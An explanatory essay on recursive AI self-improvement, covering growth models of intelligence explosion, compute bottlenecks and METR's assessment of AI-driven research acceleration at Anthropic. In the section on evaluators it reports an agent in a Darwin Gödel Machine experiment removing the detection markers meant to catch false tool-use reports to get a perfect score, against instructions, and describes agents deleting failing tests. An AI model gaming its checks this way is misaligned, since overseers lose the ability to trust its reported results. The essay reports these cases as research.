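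In September 2026, Duan and colleagues proposed a scale with five levels of self-improvement. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) describes it as a roadmap to "the last AI built by humans". People lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, the system increasingly finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them, and at the top level it improves the process of improvement itself. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), Bai, Bai and colleagues place their own robotics system on the first three levels. The system carries out improvements, chooses a strategy and gathers experience, but its procedure for making improvements never changes.

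The Darwin Gödel Machine is arguably an attempt at the top level, since each edit changes the agent that may make the next edit. Showing that a system belongs there is harder, because 80 rounds of attempts could produce a better final agent even if the system never got better at making improvements. The right test would be to give the first and last agents the same program to improve, with the same budget, and compare the results.

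*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure, but only 4 compared earlier and later procedures from the same starting point with equal budgets. Only 22% of the 90 evaluated the results of running the whole process more than once. Most evidence for recursive self-improvement therefore shows that the procedure's products got better, not that the procedure itself did.

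In robotics experiments by Bai and colleagues, an AI model wrote programs for a simulated two-armed robot. Repairing its previous program beat a complete rewrite in 8 out of 8 comparisons, but won only 5 to 3 against the best of several rewrites. Some of what looked like learning from experience may just have been the advantage of having more attempts.

### Why the evaluator is the hardest part to remove

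People could in principle hand over most of their decisions in these systems to machines. A training loop could use the best model it produces as the next starting model, and AI systems already help design chips. The evaluator is an exception because a system that controls its own evaluator can easily score well without improving.

A coding agent that can edit both its program and the tests that judge it can raise its score by learning to write better code or, much more easily, by deleting the tests it fails. Something similar happened in an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool, and detected such reports with special markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to.

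Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Improves the Robot?* that a system's internal checker can judge changes to the rest of the system, but if it also judged changes to itself, the system could learn to satisfy its own standard without becoming any better. They therefore require an outside evaluator that the improvement process cannot read, train on or modify. Chen and colleagues cite an example of this problem from a self-play study, in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the model's accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

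Even an unbiased evaluator can mislead if its scores are noisy. Suppose a system tries eight changes that have no effect, and chance gives the test scores a standard deviation of two points. The best of the eight will score almost three points too high on average, so a system that always keeps the highest-scoring change will record an improvement that isn't real. Tests that weren't used to choose the change would expose this error, but 40% of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' audit did not report using any.

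Some researchers have begun to let systems change parts of their own evaluators. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a system that revises its diagnostic tools when they fail to explain problems in training. The system outperformed a setup designed by human engineers, though its designers still needed a separate benchmark to establish this. According to *No Second Run* (2026), a system cannot improve reliably without an external signal, and if the signal is weak, the process degenerates because the system confirms its own errors or its outputs become less varied.

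*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) goes further and proposes as a law that systems can improve themselves only in domains where results can be checked, and that capability determines only whether doing so is worth the effort. This fits the systems above, which all worked on games, code or puzzles with definite answers. It may be too strong as a law, because results can be checked with varying reliability. A system could still learn from a teacher who marks essays inconsistently if there were enough essays, but it would learn more slowly and be more likely to pick up the teacher's quirks instead of how to write.

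An external evaluator doesn't have to be human. Natural selection worked without a judge, because some organisms left more descendants than others. One could select programs in the same way by letting them compete for computing time and copying those that got the most, without a human choosing the standard of success for each program. But this would favour programs that are good at getting computing time, which need not require intelligence, just as bacteria thrive without brains. People keep control of the evaluator partly so that they can select for the ability they want.

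### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that experiments like A-Evolve-Training show a convincing path to full recursive self-improvement. He pointed out that systems in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have improved themselves through feedback for decades (UA.News, *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, 2026). He thinks it is much harder to build an AI that conducts its own research, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world.

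Bentley is right that the loop is old, but it can now alter more than it could before. AlphaZero could adjust only the weights of a network that people had designed, while the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite most of an agent's program and A-Evolve-Training could change the data and methods that produce a model. This is real progress towards the research and training on his list. There has been little progress towards the hardware, where AlphaEvolve contributed a small simplification that engineers still had to check and approve.

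His point about the real world is the most serious, because all of these loops depend on trials that are quick and can fail harmlessly. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without consequence. Bai and colleagues wanted robot programs that never triggered a safety stop, but even 100 simulated trials without one would show only that the rate was probably below 3.6%. Showing that it was below one in 10,000 would take around 30,000 trials without a stop. A computer can run that many simulations, but a physical robot, at five minutes per trial, would need more than three months of continuous operation. The system would also have to repeat the trials before keeping each new version.

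## When self-improvement speeds up and when it stalls

A system that keeps improving itself could speed up, hold a steady pace or slow almost to a halt. Better software can do more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each further one takes more work. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that describes the balance between these effects in human research, and most of the recent models of self-improvement use a version of it.

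### The growth equation

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

dS/dt = k R^a S^(1−b)

The left side is the speed at which S rises, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra research helps. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If *b* is positive, the percentage falls as the software gets better, so progress slows unless research effort keeps growing.

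Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R (and choosing units so that the constant stays the same) gives

dS/dt = k S^(1+a−b)

The growth rate is then k S^(a−b). Growth is faster than exponential if *a* exceeds *b*, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if *a* is less than *b*.

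Suppose that the first doubling of S takes 12 months and *a* is 1. The outcome depends heavily on *b*:

| *b* | First four doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 75 years |

When *b* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit within 12 / (1 − 1/√2) ≈ 41 months. When *b* is 1.5, the software still improves without limit, but few people would call that an explosion, because each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the last.

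Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that when S measures efficiency, the amount of AI labour explodes, not its intelligence. This is not enough for Chalmers's amplification premise, since a billion copies of a mediocre researcher might never have a brilliant idea. Ord still treats the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also spend some of their time making their successors more intelligent.

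### Why the model must fail before infinity

In the fast case, the tenth doubling takes 16 days, the twentieth takes 12 hours and the thirtieth takes 23 minutes. Nobody knows how to design, train and test a new model in 23 minutes. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the curve to reach infinity.

His explanation is that self-improvement happens in rounds, whose length he calls the generation time. If every round takes at least a day, for example, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite, however large the gains. Reaching infinity by a fixed date requires the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their lengths add up to a finite time.

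The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. In his example, computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling these systems think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. In reality, chip designers also need factories, and doubling the speed at which designers think doesn't double the speed of construction. Ord estimates that some rounds of AI improvement take seconds, such as rewriting the software around a model, while better pretraining takes months and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. The quick rounds affect only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements early.

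Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened each round, then continue at a very fast exponential rate once the rounds couldn't get any shorter. Later it would level off as the software approached a ceiling. The ceiling might come from the hardware, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data, and could be far below the greatest intelligence physics allows.

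Despite all this, the equation can still be useful. If the ceiling is a thousand times above the starting point, the equation could be roughly right for all ten doublings in the table. But these complications do make forecasting harder. Ord shows that growth rates can rise forever without the curve reaching infinity (for example, 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on), and that returns over a limited period can't establish whether a process will eventually explode.

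### Bostrom's takeoff model

Bostrom used a simpler formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by its quality, that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Intelligence can grow faster than that only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, or if optimization power grows faster than intelligence.

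Bostrom supposes that developers working at a constant rate would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software together. Each doubling adds more than the one before for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling. Then the system starts to contribute. If it initially contributes as much as its developers, and its contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence I, then

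dI/dt = c (1 + I) I

where I starts at 1 and *c* is the growth rate the developers could achieve alone. In this model, as Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Bostrom in effect sets *a* to 1 and *b* to 0 in the growth equation, which means ideas never get harder to find. He suggests several reasons recalcitrance might stay low. Developers could simplify an emulated brain to run faster, give a system far more to read, or move it to better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of this could happen but sees no reason to think the gains would last. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a system's progress might speed up once it relies mainly on its own general reasoning. Thorstad replies that these are hopes for which Bostrom gives no evidence. Thorstad seems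 right about sustained growth, but even one-off gains could matter a great deal if they came just as AI took over most AI research.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad also objects to Bostrom's use of history. Chips did improve exponentially, but research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up the pace only by using far more money and labour. This supports Thorstad's claim that good ideas become harder to find, which is the best supported of his five general reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. Other fields have the same problem. A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 new drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would face this problem too, because the difficulty is in the problems and not in whoever works on them.

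However, the growth equation already includes this effect, and the chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they look. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If *a* is 1, an eighteenfold fall in productivity over those doublings implies that *b* is only about 0.2. If AI could do everything involved in improving chips, each doubling would then take about 0.57 times as long as the last. This shows that an explosion can happen even as ideas get harder to find, as long as they don't get harder faster than the supply of researchers grows. It isn't a forecast, since AI can't yet build chip factories.

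Bottlenecks are a different kind of obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. For example, if AI does nine months' work on a ten-month project a thousand times faster than people did, the project still takes slightly more than a month, because people still need a month for their part.

Defenders can reply that the slow tenth could shrink. If AI learns to do most of it, leaving a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundredfold. The limit may also be higher in practice than in Thorstad's example, because researchers can sometimes do more of one task to make up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. If people do a tenth of the tasks and no task can make up for another, research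 output can rise at most tenfold. If tasks can make up for one another to the moderate degree that Tadepalli assumes, the limit rises to about 370-fold.

Thorstad's point about physical constraints is hard to deny. The smallest transistors are already about ten times as wide as an atom, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and circuits overheat if too much energy goes through them. But software can improve without better chips. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Software also has limits, which determine where growth ends, but growth could still speed up before reaching them.

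Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but it would be odd to claim that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance.

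For chess and Go, this result depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that the programs' Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. His point doesn't cover weather or oil, and it doesn't help show that intelligence grows exponentially, since neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. Researchers should instead measure how much a better system adds to AI research, because the feedback depends on that.

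Finally, Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Defenders can point out that accelerating growth has happened before. Ord describes a 1993 study in which the economist Michael Kremer found that for most of the last million years the human population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. In Kremer's model, more people had more ideas, and better technology supported more people. Thorstad draws the opposite lesson from population, because a well-known 1960 model extended the acceleration and projected an infinite population by 2026, whereas forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Past population growth therefore makes a long acceleration less extraordinary, but it also shows that forecasts can fail badly when they assume the feedback will continue.

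### Whether labour can replace computing power

AI researchers would also need computing power for experiments, because the usual way to find out whether an idea improves a model is to train one with it. The reasoning so far leaves this out. If a company suddenly had ten million AI researchers but no additional chips for experiments, many of their ideas might wait a long time to be tested.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to minimise its costs will raise its ratio of computing to staff by about σ%. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A common formula for research effort, with computing power K and labour L, is

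F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on computing. Suppose that both inputs start at 1, with equal weights, and labour then increases a millionfold while computing stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 250,000-fold. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, and no further amount of labour can raise it beyond that.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for the growth equation once AI can do everything a human researcher can. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that *a* exceeds *b*. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort, so growth can keep accelerating only if *b* is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

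They then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they compared the ratio of research computing to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of computing. Their estimate was 2.58, which means labour and computing are good substitutes.

But researchers may need to test ideas on models almost as large as the best existing ones, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. This gave a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour produces no progress without extra experiments.

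Estimates of whether computing can substitute for research labour conflict because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If we use the price of computing, which fell, they were choosing it over labour, so the two must be substitutes. But if we use the price of a near-frontier experiment, and it rose even faster than wages, companies spent more because they couldn't do without those experiments.

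Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they admit it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The two figures may define training differently, but the contrast shows how uncertain the data are.

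People who expect an explosion have several answers to the second estimate. AI researchers could think harder about which experiments are worth running, or learn more from small ones. A company could also stop making its largest models bigger and look for ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so that the same chips could run more and more full-scale experiments. Even if computing eventually becomes the bottleneck, that may not happen immediately. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that with complementary inputs an acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". Epoch adds that nobody has a good estimate of how soon that would happen, though complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy.

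A related worry is that better algorithms may need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. If companies stopped adding chips, some of the improvements AI researchers found would be of little use. A reasonable but untested reply is that human researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected more chips every year, and that AI researchers with a fixed supply would look for different methods.

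Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, blame experts' disagreement on flawed data and models. A better test would be for a company to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest a cheaper alternative, asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

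### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli objects to a different assumption in the growth equation, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Taken literally, this implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks.

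An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does far more of the work it can already do, but the remaining tasks still have to be done by people. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks, so each gets less. Tadepalli measures each by its returns, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (For capability, he uses the limit that the remaining human tasks place on output.) An explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

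From data on recent progress, including METR's time horizons, he estimates capability returns of 3.45 and efficiency returns of 1.07. The efficiency figure plays the same role as *a* divided by *b* in the growth equation, so his best estimate is almost exactly on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. The 95% interval for efficiency returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52. He also ran simulations with values drawn from the whole range of uncertainty, and 49% of them produced an explosion. That share was 85% in the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and zero in the fifth with the slowest.

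The 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers. A shortage of computing power for experiments or for training new models could prevent an explosion even if both his conditions hold. The more useful result is that the biggest uncertainty is about how fast AI companies' software becomes more efficient, which the companies could measure.

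### What the 2026 estimates imply

Cunningham and colleagues take more account of how capable each new model is. They ask whether AI progress could speed up without any growth in human labour or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

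1. The return to research, which is *a*/*b* in the growth equation. They set it at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
2. The extra research effort that comes from a slightly more capable model. They have almost no direct evidence about this.
3. The extra capability that comes from more efficient software. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, each 1% gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 points.

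Each additional point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15% for the improvement to sustain itself. At 15%, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the next model, the better model raises research effort by about 1%, and the extra research produces another 1% gain in efficiency. Successive gains grow if a point adds more than 15% and shrink if it adds less.

To see how close companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period had not clearly established that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, at which the gain would have been more than ninefold.

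Even 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. The fourfold figure comes from the engineers' own impressions, and it covers only human work, while research also depends on computing power. But the value of a point seems to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the next few points could be worth more than the last 16.

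The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. If the higher estimate is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet strong enough is reasonable but fragile, and it depends on the same quantity that most affects Tadepalli's results.

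An acceleration could also be brief. Some parts of AI development have little room for improvement. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfect code can only make it twice as fast. METR tested AI agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but mostly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour kept producing gains for much longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI will help more with some parts of the work than with others, and the parts it helps least will then limit overall progress.

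The acceleration could also be narrow. The loop needs only the skills that improve AI software, and progress in those could accelerate while progress in law or medicine did not. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, in work that is easy to check, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would not produce a superintelligence unless the fast-improving systems discovered methods that helped in other fields. One such method might be a way for models to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

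Growth could also speed up even if the software loop is too weak on its own. More capable models generate more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to build even more capable models. Computing power grows in this loop, so experiments are less of a bottleneck than when it is fixed. But this loop is slower because it requires new factories, power stations and data centres, which other people can block. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

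## How much AI now speeds up its own development

Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on how much each better model adds to AI research, and outsiders have mostly had to rely on the companies' own claims about that. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, though much of the evidence for this is secret.

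### What METR measured

METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists the data METR could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, code output, surveys of how much AI helped each team, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

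In the main measurement, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, it would now be rising by 19, which doesn't mean that the models became twice as capable.

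The result depends a lot on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The figure presumably changes with the set of models because such an index estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so adding models can change all the scores. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the lower figure. The Anthropic-only index may have understated the company's earlier progress, which would make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make 1.4 too low.

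Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that the public can't use (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that harder to argue. But a few models at the end of a series can have a large effect on a growth rate, so the next few will be a useful check on whether the pace has changed.

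METR is less certain of the estimate than the confidence interval suggests. It thinks a doubling is likely for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team didn't fully agree. METR says the estimate could be too high because the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, at which models have improved most, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But the estimate could be too low if Anthropic is now automating more of its research and the effects haven't yet appeared in the scores.

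### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that buying more chips doesn't explain why Anthropic sped up, because the computing power the company used for training did not start growing any faster. Added computing power still contributed to progress, but only about as much per year as before.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, that share means AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. By these estimates, AI's contribution has grown but can't explain the whole year's progress.

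This guess is much harder to check than the acceleration itself. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can see the index scores and dispute the analysis, but they can't see METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Seeing them might not settle the question, because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

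Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable if the details do explain how to speed up research. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of access, but thinks Congress should ask to see the full report of about 100 pages.

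Anthropic has conflicting incentives when it reports how much AI speeds up its research. It plans to sell shares to the public in November, and investors may like to hear that its research has doubled in speed. But a doubling is also a warning threshold in its safety policy, which gives it a reason to report a lower figure. METR's independence is therefore valuable, though it is no substitute for published evidence.

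### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' output by around 10, a factor called the research uplift. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Her calculation starts with the two sources of better models, which are more computing power for training and better methods of using it. Let C be the computing power and M the factor by which better methods multiply its effect. Cotra treats capability as the product of M and C, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates:

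g = g_M + g_C

If *g* doubles while computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply all the extra growth. M then has to grow at a rate of 2(g_M + g_C) − g_C, which is 2 + g_C/g_M times its old rate. Methods have to improve three times as fast if they used to contribute as much as computing power, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to contribute twice as much. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, and she widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

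Next, she accounts for researchers' need for computing power to test their ideas. She assumes that labour L and computing power for experiments K are about equally important, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(L × K). If K grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. The uplift therefore had to be 4 to 9 when the acceleration began.

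The uplift has to be higher now because ideas get harder to find. Suppose each improvement takes 10% more work than the last. A company that makes four improvements a year needs 46% more labour by the end of the year, which it might get by hiring. If it speeds up to ten improvements a year, it needs 159% more. If it still hires at the old rate, the uplift has to rise by a factor of about 1.8 during the year to maintain the new pace, so an uplift of 6 would have to become nearly 11. For this reason, Cotra raises her estimate to about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

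Most of the uncertainty comes from the first number. Her method gives very different results for the various figures that METR considers plausible:

| Overall pace compared with before | Required pace of finding better methods | Required uplift when the acceleration began |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.35 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

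The ranges depend on whether methods previously contributed as much as computing power or twice as much, and they assume AI caused all of the acceleration. If AI accounts for only 80% of the acceleration from 1 to 1.9, the uplift falls to between 4.3 and 6. An uplift of 10 is therefore a reasonable estimate if METR's central figure is right, but the lower figure of 1.4 would imply an uplift of only about 3, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

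The assumption about experiments matters nearly as much. Cotra's formula corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates. If the elasticity were 2, making labour easier to substitute for experiments, an uplift of 3.3 to 6.1 would make discoveries two to three times as fast. If it were 0.5, no amount of labour could even double the rate of discovery. So if AI labour has caused most of the acceleration, a severe shortage of experiments can't yet be holding Anthropic back. But Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, in which case they needed less help from AI. METR's confident finding doesn't rule this out, because it is only about computing power for training.

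### What staff and companies report about themselves

Anthropic's employees report a productivity gain close to Cotra's estimate. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. This was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Cotra notes that this closely matches her own estimate. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company (Infobae). An engineer who writes a program in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for a colleague to approve it or for chips to become available. Also, the employees were describing their newest model, which can't have sped up a whole year of progress.

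A similar dispute arose over the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported earlier in 2026. Taken literally, the figure means that AI helps the company as much as if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as writing code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it is very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point. Cotra's calculation, run backwards, converts a fourfold uplift into an overall pace 1.5 to 1.7 times the old one, and a twelvefold uplift into 2.2 to 2.6 times. METR's main estimate lies between these ranges, so the employees' figures aren't absurd, but it is too imprecise to confirm either one.

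In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer. Previous METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including the results of its own tests.

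Figures about code don't depend on anyone's impressions, but they measure how much code is produced, not how much faster AI development goes. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software. Each engineer merges about eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code don't measure quality. Writing code is also only part of the job, so the rest of the work limits the overall speedup.

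Another of Anthropic's tests asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The models have become much better at this task, but that doesn't mean Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast, because engineers have already optimised the code it uses in practice. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares.

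### The thresholds that companies have set

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, treats a large enough acceleration as a warning sign. Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, which sets two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

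Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version that METR read was less certain. The private report's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public wording accurately summarized the central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to 2.

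METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's later estimates are inconsistent. Mowshowitz reports that the system card (a technical report on a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in September, and that the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering documents in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

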